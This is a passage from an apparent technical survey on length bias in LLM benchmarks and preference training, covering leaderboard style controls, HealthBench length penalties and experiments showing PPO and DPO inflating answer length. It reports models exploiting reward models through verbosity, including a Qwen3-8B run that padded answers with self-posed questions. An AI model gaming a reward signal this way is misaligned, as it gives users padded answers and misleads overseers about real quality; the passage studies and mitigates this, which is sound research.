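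The website was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is an open-source package for calculating the rankings, with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena states in its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it releases part of its voting data and has logged every change to its method since July 2025. Outsiders can therefore rerun the ranking on the released votes with and without the style adjustment.

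Scale AI uses a similar regression for its leaderboard. People chat with a model they choose in Scale's application, which occasionally shows them a second, anonymous answer for comparison. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. The regression controls for differences in token count, formatting and loading time.

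The table shows how each control changed the ranks of five models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
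| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote long answers quickly. It fell five places when Scale AI controlled for length. It rose two places when they controlled for loading time, because people tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggest that people may associate a longer wait with more careful work. The model o3 often returned plain text, which explains why it rose from rank 9 to rank 5 when Scale AI controlled for formatting. A leaderboard's rankings can therefore differ considerably depending on which features of "style" it adjusts for.

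The definition of a length difference also matters. The next table applies the three definitions to the same pairs of answers, assuming a standard deviation of 300 tokens for AlpacaEval.

| Lengths in tokens | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 500 |

The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Chatbot Arena's formula gives the same length difference for answers of 40 and 20 tokens as for answers of 1,000 and 500 tokens. The other two formulas treat the 40-token and 20-token answers as almost equal in length.

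AlpacaEval estimates a separate effect of length for each model, while Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown use everyone's votes to estimate one effect shared by all models. With a shared effect, a developer has much less to gain from truncating one model's bad answers, because those answers barely change the estimate. However, every model then receives the same correction per unit of length, whether or not its extra text is useful.

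### Matching answers of similar length

Matching avoids the need to estimate an effect. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca, in which every prompt has five reference answers. GPT-4 wrote them to fit bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band:

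matched win rate = 100 × share of prompts where Q(z_m | x) > Q(z_k | x)

Q is the quality the judge perceives, z_m is the model's answer to prompt x, and z_k is the reference answer from length band k, the band that includes the length of z_m. A 350-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words, and a 700-word answer with one of 600 to 800.

The method follows from a theory of why judges prefer longer answers. Hu and colleagues assume that perceived quality depends on the sum of two components:

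Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Desirability (D) is the probability that the judge finds an answer acceptable for reasons unrelated to its length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass (H) is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which rises when the answer adds new content but not when it repeats earlier content.

The researchers tested the two components by giving GPT-4 different instructions and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times left information mass unchanged but lowered the win rate below 50 per cent. Biased, illogical or abusive answers with about as much information as the originals also had win rates below 50 per cent. When the instructions changed only the amount of detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

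These results fit the theory, but they do not establish that the components simply add together. For instance, a wrong answer with many details might be worse than a wrong answer with few. The formula would rate the more detailed answer higher if both were equally undesirable.

Hu and colleagues then had people compare answers that GPT-4 wrote under three instructions. The "Quality Enhancement" instruction was to write relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. The table gives win rates in per cent, first against AlpacaEval's usual baseline and then against references from the matching band.

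| Instruction | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Length-controlled win rates estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues conclude that these rates are unreliable because they differ by 7 to 24 points from people's choices in the second column, but those people saw answers of different lengths. The fourth column is a better standard, and the gaps there are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The judge in AdapAlpaca still did better, coming within about 1 point of people's choices each time.

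Matching has its own weaknesses. The bands are wide, so a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word reference, and in the lowest band a 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. This may partly explain why concise answers won only 29.6 per cent of matched comparisons. The references could also be poor for some prompts, since a question that needs 50 words has no good 900-word answer.

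Comparing answers of similar length can't show that a model writes too much. Hu and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words to a shorter baseline, while people preferred the baseline. When the baseline was also long, GPT-4 and people agreed. But this comparison doesn't reflect that a user who wanted a quick verdict would still have been worse off with the long answer.

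### A fixed charge for length in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. A language model grades each answer against criteria written by experts, such as whether it mentions a particular warning sign. Longer answers have more opportunities to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for the length of the final response, as described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

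adjusted score = raw score − c × (L − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, using 2,000 characters as the baseline. Answers lose points for every 500 characters above the baseline and gain points at the same rate below it. The rate per 500 characters is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (which covers requests from clinicians), 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI does not tell the models about the adjustment in their prompts.

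GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a raw HealthBench score of 55.6 and a mean response length of 1,764 characters. Its adjusted score is 55.6 + 2.99 × 236 / 500 = 57.0. The table compares it with three earlier models.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
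| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Of the eight models OpenAI tested, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. The reversal depends on the size of the length penalty. GPT-5.1 would stay ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench with any penalty below about 1.75 points, including the 1.47 points OpenAI uses for HealthBench Professional. Readers can make such calculations themselves because OpenAI publishes the raw score and mean length beside each adjusted score.

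The system card does not explain how OpenAI chose the four length penalties and refers to the HealthBench Professional paper for the full procedure. How OpenAI chose them affects what an adjusted score means. If it estimated a penalty by measuring how much a model's score rises when the model writes more, the adjustment cancels the benchmark's tendency to reward length. If it chose the penalty by judgement, the adjustment reflects how much OpenAI thinks a response should lose for taking more of the reader's time.

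The adjustment also has no lower limit on length. An empty answer would gain 4 × 2.99, or about 12 points, on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard. Excess length, by contrast, cannot fall below zero. A model that writes almost nothing would still score badly on HealthBench because it would meet few criteria, but an answer of 1,000 characters can get a higher adjusted score than a somewhat more complete one of 2,000.

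Anthropic reports both raw and length-adjusted scores in the Claude Opus 5 system card and says it used OpenAI's published method. The adjustment lowered the model's score from 67.1 to 57.8 on HealthBench and from 73.4 to 59.8 on HealthBench Professional. If the length penalties were the same as those above, its answers averaged about 3,600 characters on HealthBench and 6,600 on HealthBench Professional, roughly twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

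The adjustment narrows the gap between the two models on HealthBench from 11.5 points to 0.8. On HealthBench Professional, it turns Claude Opus 5's lead of 9.3 points into a deficit of 0.7. These differences are only a rough guide, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Two companies can apply the same formula for length and still get different results if one company's grader is stricter.

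### The objection that adjustment removes real quality

When an answer is longer because it contains more useful information, correcting for length may remove some of the credit it deserves. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medicines. In 50 answers, it adds a necessary warning that the baseline omits, and it wins 70 per cent of those comparisons. The other 50 answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins half of them. Its raw win rate is therefore 60 per cent.

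A regression on length would attribute the difference between 70 and 50 per cent to the extra words. If we ignore regularisation and the prompt term, the length-controlled win rate would be 50 per cent, so the model would get no credit for its warnings.

Now suppose the extra text only repeats the answer, and the judge has a length bias. If the lengths and verdicts are the same as before, the length-controlled win rate is again 50 per cent, but this time it is correct. The objection therefore holds only in the first case. The regression cannot distinguish the two cases because its data are identical in both, so someone has to examine what the extra text contains.

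Li and colleagues accept that length and quality may have a common cause. In their example, working through a reasoning question step by step is likely to make the answer both longer and better. The same problem arises with loading time in SEAL Showdown. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from rank 2 to rank 7 when the ranking controlled for loading time. But Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts, so the control may have partly penalized better answers.

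Experiments by Hu and colleagues further support the objection. Their judge preferred a single answer to the same answer repeated three times, so it was not rewarding length alone. Answers written with the Quality Enhancement prompt had a length-controlled win rate of 49.4 per cent, which suggests that they were no better than the baseline's. Yet people preferred them 58.9 per cent of the time even when the reference was in the same length band. The regression seems to have removed some of the real difference in quality, unless GPT-4 wrote worse references when it had to reach a set number of words.

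Defenders of adjustment can point to the prompting test, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9 per cent when asked for brevity and 64.3 per cent when asked for detail, though its knowledge and skill were the same. Any user can add such a request, and a leaderboard meant to compare models should not score the same model so differently because of one sentence in the prompt. The raw result may be more relevant to users who care about the answers a product gives by default.

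Dubois and colleagues found that AlpacaEval agreed more with people's votes in Chatbot Arena after they removed the judge's preference for length. If that preference had merely reflected what people value, agreement should have fallen. But the votes were not adjusted for length, and people also tend to vote for longer answers. The result therefore suggests that the automatic judge gave length too much weight, not that length should have no weight. A partial correction might have produced even closer agreement.

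This reply also does not apply to Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown, where people already cast the votes. Adjusting those votes for length overrules a preference that users expressed, so it needs a separate justification. For factual questions, one justification is the evidence that longer explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their judgement. That evidence is less persuasive for a request such as a bedtime story, where a reader who prefers the longer version is probably right about what they enjoy.

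With HealthBench's fixed length penalty, an extra 500 characters must add at least 2.99 points to be worthwhile. If adding a 500-character paragraph about warning signs to a 2,000-character answer raises its score from 60 to 65, the adjusted score is about 62. If the paragraph adds only 2 points, the adjusted score falls to about 59. The penalty is therefore fair only if the criteria give enough weight to what matters, since a warning about a rare but fatal reaction might earn few points even when it is the most important sentence in the answer.

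Li and colleagues plan to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would remove the influence of differences between models. But the longer versions might also contain more useful facts, as with edited answers.

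## How much of the gain from preference training is length

Training experiments can test more directly why a model's answers became longer and whether it needed the extra text to improve, because researchers can change the reward and then measure both length and quality. Adjusting a finished comparison for length can't show either of these things.

### A length check on summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used preference training to teach OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. The models first learned to imitate the posters' own summaries, then were trained further with PPO, using people's comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation.

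The trained models also wrote longer summaries than the posters had. Stiennon and colleagues controlled for this with a logistic regression much like the one AlpacaEval adopted four years later, measuring length as the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. At equal length, their 6.7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of about 65 per cent against the posters' summaries, about 5 points lower than without the control. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

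The aim was to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so they had little room to grow longer. Length might have accounted for a larger share of the gain without that limit.

The third of the gain that the regression assigns to length probably includes information that readers wanted. People rated the trained models' summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but the clearest gain was in coverage of the post's important points. When the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised news articles, its summaries averaged only 175 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher on a 7-point quality scale. For the articles' reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the increase was 0.14 points.

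A later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), changed the instructions to the judges instead of correcting their choices for length afterwards. Judges comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one were told to treat those lengths as budgets and decide which summary made better use of its budget. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

### Reward gains at similar lengths

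In 2023, Singhal and colleagues focused their experiments on length and found a much larger effect. They used PPO to train Llama-7B on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human comparisons), Stack (forum upvotes) and RLCD (pairs written by a language model).

To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They calculated how much the average reward in each bin changed with training, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the reward gain at similar lengths, and dividing it by the total gain gives the share that length does not explain.

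In an invented example with two length bins, 90 of 100 answers are short before training and have an average reward of 0, while 10 are long and average 0.8. After training, 10 are short and average 0.1, while 90 are long and average 0.9. The overall average rises from 0.08 to 0.82, a gain of 0.74. The gain within each bin is only 0.1, so features other than length account for about 14 per cent of the improvement.

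The table gives the actual results. The last column comes from runs with a KL weight of 0.12 instead of 0.04.

| Dataset | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Reward gain not due to length | Same, with stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 57% |

Singhal and colleagues added the runs with a stronger KL penalty because standard training on WebGPT and Stack had lengthened answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. The 2 per cent for WebGPT is therefore based on a small overlap, and 15 per cent may be the better estimate. The figure for Stack is high because the starting model's answers were already close to the token limit, so training could not raise the reward much by lengthening them.

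These percentages describe the reward model's scores, which are a poor guide to quality on WebGPT. The scores matched people's choices there only 61.5 per cent of the time, and always picking the longer answer would have matched them 55.7 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' estimate of a third, by contrast, describes people's preferences.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that used only length:

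reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. For WebGPT, a 156-token answer scores 1, and answers of 100 and 212 tokens both score 0.64. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or relevant.

They compared this with two variations. One removed the KL penalty. In the other, the starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt with no further training, and the researchers kept the longest. The table shows how often the simulated annotators preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, with average length in tokens in brackets.

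| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Length-only reward, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so the differences between the two rewards are too small to rank them.

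The last column of the table shows that on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers did no better than chance or only slightly better, even though it was longer than the average answer from the length-only run. This doesn't fit the idea that the annotators simply preferred longer answers, or the similar interpretation in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) that most of the apparent gain is length and not content.

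Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused this change. A model can easily reach a target length by repeating itself, but the penalty discourages repetition because it is unlike the starting model's usual writing. To write more, the model has to add description and detail instead. The runs without a KL penalty support this explanation, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer but won less often.

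On Stack, by contrast, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57 to 59 per cent of comparisons. Either longer technical answers were more useful or the annotators had a length bias. Without human readers, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result still reflects badly on the learned reward models. Singhal and colleagues trained them on between 18,000 and 100,000 preference pairs, yet the models did no better than a formula that doesn't use the answer's content.

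### Attempts to stop the growth

If length was only a side effect of training, it should have been possible to prevent the growth and keep the improvement. Singhal and colleagues tried changes to PPO and to the reward model's training data. Their four changes to PPO were:

- dividing each reward by the recent spread of rewards, after subtracting the recent average
- raising the KL weight to 0.12
- adding (1 − length / N) × σ to the reward, where N is a target length and σ is the recent standard deviation of rewards, so that longer answers score lower
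- replacing overlong answers in each training batch with other answers from the batch

They also trained three new reward models. For the first, they balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. For the second, they added pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different one. For the third, they kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

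The next table compares each version with standard PPO, so 50 per cent means equally good. Average length is again in brackets, and a dash means the paper gives no result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Version | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (94) | 50% (257) |
| Starting model | 42% (100) | 37% (59) | 42% (203) |
| Scaled rewards | 49% (128) | 41% (82) | 46% (249) |
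| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 43% (97) | 45% (250) |
| Length penalty | – | 44% (72) | – |
| Long answers replaced | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | – | 44% (82) | 57% (148) |
| Added off-topic pairs | 49% (139) | 44% (112) | 58% (256) |
| Uncertain pairs only | 44% (141) | 50% (97) | 44% (244) |

No change worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, three versions cut length by 40 to 45 per cent and still won 48 or 49 per cent of comparisons, so the annotators saw little value in the last 90 to 100 tokens of the standard answers. On RLCD, every version that shortened answers did significantly worse.

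The balanced version on Stack provides the clearest evidence that preference training can improve answers without lengthening them. Its answers were 27 per cent shorter than the starting model's, yet they beat standard PPO's answers 57 per cent of the time.

Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. Part of that fall may be because balancing discards data. Also, if the longer answer is preferred more often in the test pairs, a reward model that ignores length can no longer use it to guess correctly. On RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

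Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each pair over several passes through the data to find out why the correlation could survive balancing. For most pairs, the models kept scoring the two answers almost equally, which suggests that they learned little from those pairs. When a model strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, and this was also the case in most of its confident mistakes. A small set of easy pairs may therefore teach a reward model to rely on length even when the full dataset is balanced.

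Larger reward models did not solve the problem. Reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate.

The effect depended on what the preferences were about. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the safest reply, so training for harmlessness does little to reward longer answers.

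### Length growth under DPO

In a brief test by Singhal and colleagues, DPO also made responses longer, even though it has no separate reward model. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 68 on RLCD and from 203 to 248 on Stack. Each increase was smaller than under PPO.

To study this growth, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summaries and on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones: 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers, as the earlier derivation predicts.

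Park and colleagues traced the growth in length to answers unlike those in the training data. On the original preference pairs, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in that reward, so the bias would not have shown up in a check of the preference data alone.

Their remedy was to subtract α from the reward for each token in the answer, which changes the DPO loss to

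loss = −log σ( m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where m is the margin in ordinary DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

The new term makes the model learn less from pairs in which people chose the longer answer, since length already explains those choices, and more from pairs in which they chose the shorter one. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With the new term and an α of 0.01, one of the values used for dialogue, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

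With the same β, the regularised models wrote much shorter answers than the ordinary ones. GPT-4 rated the shorter answers slightly higher on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. If GPT-4 favoured longer answers, these ratings may understate the quality of the shorter ones.

A developer can also shorten DPO's answers by raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty. Park and colleagues compared this with length regularisation at the same average length. The length-regularised models had higher win rates, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries, and had moved further from the starting model as measured by KL divergence. Much of what models learn from preference training is thus separate from length, and a strong KL penalty suppresses that learning along with length.

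Controlling length also kept training useful for longer. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. The regularised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO first learns to write more, because that is easiest, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

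They tested one model size on two fairly small datasets, and each comparison used only 256 answers. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives some support from a larger test. It compares DPO with a version that balances how strongly training responds to preferred and rejected answers. Across 16 combinations of settings, the new version had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in 13 but a higher raw win rate in only 9, and it wrote shorter answers in 12. Part of DPO's raw win rate in these runs seems to come from length.

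### Evidence from newer models

Llama-7B and Pythia 2.8B are small, old models, but training has lengthened the answers of newer models too. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers from a model trained with PPO approached the maximum length it could generate. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO using only a reward model's score as the reward. The model began adding its own questions to its answers and then answering those too.

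Total output can grow during preference training for reasons other than a judge's length bias. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that output lengthened rapidly while NVIDIA trained one of its models on preferences. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, although the reward model judged only the final answer. NVIDIA then added a reward for brevity, which cut verbosity by 30 per cent without reducing accuracy.

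Newer experiments also suggest that models can keep most of the improvement from preference training without the growth in length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model with and without a length penalty. They report that the model trained with the penalty gained as much reward as the one trained without it, using far fewer tokens.

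*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two other models. Its reward model came from the Skywork family, whose members penalised verbose maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' test. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks, with average token counts in brackets. In the last column, shorter answers get a bonus, but only among those that the reward model scores above average.

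| Model | Before training | Reward model alone | Reward model and brevity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.5 (3,792) | 32.0 (4,207) | 32.3 (2,845) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.0 (6,571) | 60.3 (7,199) | 60.0 (4,904) |

Training on the reward model alone lengthened output by about 10 per cent, compared with 130 per cent in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run. With the bonus, output was a quarter shorter than before training, and the gain in score was 98 to 102 per cent of the gain without it. These gains therefore did not require longer output.

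However, the token counts include hidden reasoning. If the bonus mainly shortened the reasoning, the visible answers could have been as long as before, in which case a judge's length bias would not have lowered their scores. Weng and colleagues also found that the method of Li, Lou and colleagues kept only 70 to 76 per cent of the gain at a similar reduction in tokens.

The gains depended heavily on an automatic judge, GPT-4.1, which scored the benchmarks for creative writing and difficult prompts where both models improved. But on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, training on the reward model alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 53.0 to 40.1. An improvement that remains after removing the effect of length may therefore still not be what users want.

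Training can also make a model's answers both longer and better. *GIFT* (2025) introduces a training method that produced longer answers than GRPO, by 95 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 40 per cent with the 32-billion-parameter one. The method also had higher length-controlled win rates, at 48.8 per cent against 35.3 for the smaller model and 61.4 against 53.1 for the larger.

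Those rates are still regression estimates. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes a similar result, in which the length-controlled win rate rose with every round of training. The paper notes that part of the gain in raw win rate may be due to length, and that the adjusted rate is consistent with the answers being more informative but does not prove it.

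## Training methods that limit length

A developer can limit length by changing the preference pairs, the reward model, or the reward that the language model receives during training. Changing the pairs or the reward model is meant to stop training from favouring length for its own sake. Changing the training reward penalises extra tokens, so it can also shorten answers when the original reward has no length bias, as with maths problems that a program checks.

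### Edited preference pairs

Most preference pairs differ in both length and content, so a reward model can't separate their effects on the judge's choice. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, created pairs that differ in only one of the two. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. It also rewrote them to change the content but keep the length, for example by replacing a detail with something less informative.

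Suppose a reward model prefers answer A, which has 150 words, to answer B, which has 60. The procedure is then:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes several versions of A at about B's length, and several of B at about A's length.
2. The reward model compares each version with the other original answer. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the researchers attribute the original preference to length.
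3. They add the reversed comparisons to the training data, such as "B is better than the 60-word version of A".
4. They also add pairs in which an original answer is better than a version of the same length with worse content.

In a test by Kim and colleagues on about 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was clearly longer, 47 per cent of the reward model's preferences depended on length. They then retrained a reward model on about 412,000 edited pairs.

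Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with 24.9 per cent of these votes and the retrained one with 49.3 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. On RewardBench, a general test made up of pairs of answers, average accuracy rose from 48.6 to 50.6 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent. The retrained model scored between 49 and 53 per cent in all four categories, which they describe as more balanced but which is also close to chance. The retraining removed a preference for length without clearly teaching the model to recognise better content.

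Language models trained on these rewards did better than the reward model tests would suggest. After PPO, the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval was 19.0 per cent with the original reward model and 37.2 per cent with the retrained one, which also led to answers that were 45 per cent shorter. The raw win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent. One possible explanation is that the edited pairs are more similar than RewardBench's pairs to the choices that arise during PPO, when all the answers come from one model.

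Another weakness of the method is that no person checks its labels. The reward model ranks B above the short version of A, and if it is wrong about the content, the error enters the new training data.

### Corrections inside the reward model

Other methods keep the original pairs and separate length from quality in the reward model's score. One of the first was ODIN (2024), whose reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training uses the correlation between score and length to shift the effect of length to the length output, and the developer then uses only the quality output as the reward.

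Later comparisons of ODIN gave conflicting results. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their own base model and found that it halved answer length but cut the raw win rate from 28.5 to 11.3 per cent. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that it did about as well as an ordinary reward model or slightly better.

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct the scores after training, which leaves the reward model itself unchanged. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method fits a regression to the scores of answers with similar lengths. The prediction is then subtracted:

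calibrated score = R(x, y) − b(L)

Here b(L) is the score the regression predicts for an answer of length L. For example, suppose answers of about 200 tokens average 1.4 and answers of about 400 tokens average 1.9. A 200-token answer with a score of 2.0 gets a calibrated score of 0.6, and a 400-token answer with a score of 2.3 gets 0.4. The shorter answer now ranks higher because its score is further above the average for its length.

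This correction takes little compute, but like the length-controlled win rate, it can lower scores that longer answers deserve. A correction fitted across many prompts can also miss how length relates to score within each prompt, as happened when Fein and colleagues tested a similar adjustment.

Zhao and colleagues object that most earlier methods assume a straight-line relation between length and score. Their own method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the relation in three stages:

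1. Train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
2. Train a small second model that receives only an answer's length and predicts the reward model's score. Its loss is −|ρ(R, f(L))|, where f(L) is the prediction and ρ is the correlation within a batch of answers.
3. Continue training the reward model with the loss

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(R, f(L))|

The first term keeps the scores in line with the preference data. The second penalises any correlation between the scores and the small model's predictions from length alone. In the third stage, the two models alternate every eight steps so that the small model can follow the bias as it changes.

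The fitted curve rose in an almost straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. A fixed penalty per token that cancels the bias in short answers would therefore be too high for long ones. It would subtract three times as much from the score of a 300-token answer as from that of a 100-token answer, even though length has raised both scores by a similar amount.

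Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained language models on the relabeled pairs with DPO. The table gives each trained model's length-controlled win rate against the same model before DPO, with its average response length (in tokens) in brackets.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Fixed charge per token | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
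| ODIN | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

FiMi-RM produced the shortest answers and the highest win rates, but AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion from its 1.5-point lead over ODIN with Gemma. The comparison also doesn't show that the curve caused the better results, because ODIN also differs from FiMi-RM in structure and training. Zhao and colleagues did not test the reward model with PPO, which they considered too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings. PPO would have been a harder test, because it can push answers well beyond the lengths on which the curve was fitted.

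Zhao and colleagues also question whether a reward should have no correlation with length at all. People often prefer thorough explanations, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail. ALBM (2025) addresses this by adding a prompt analyser to the two-output design. In simplified form, its score is

R(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(y)

where the weight w(x) depends on the prompt. A question about the freezing point of water could have a weight near zero, while a request for a detailed lesson plan could have a positive one. The analyser must therefore judge how much text a question needs. This is the same judgement that makes excess length hard to measure for open-ended requests.

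### Subtracting a charge or multiplying by a factor

The simplest change to the training reward is to subtract a penalty for each token. If the penalty is too high, a short wrong answer can score better than a long right one. The table shows this for a penalty of 0.0012 per token, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column shows the scores when the reward is instead multiplied by a factor that falls with length, using the formula explained below.

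| Answer | Original reward | After subtracting the charge | After multiplying by the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 50 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Wrong, 50 tokens | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

When the length penalty is subtracted from the reward, the wrong 50-token answer scores 0.14 higher than the right 1,000-token answer. When the reward is multiplied by a length factor instead, wrong answers score zero and right answers score above zero, whatever their length.

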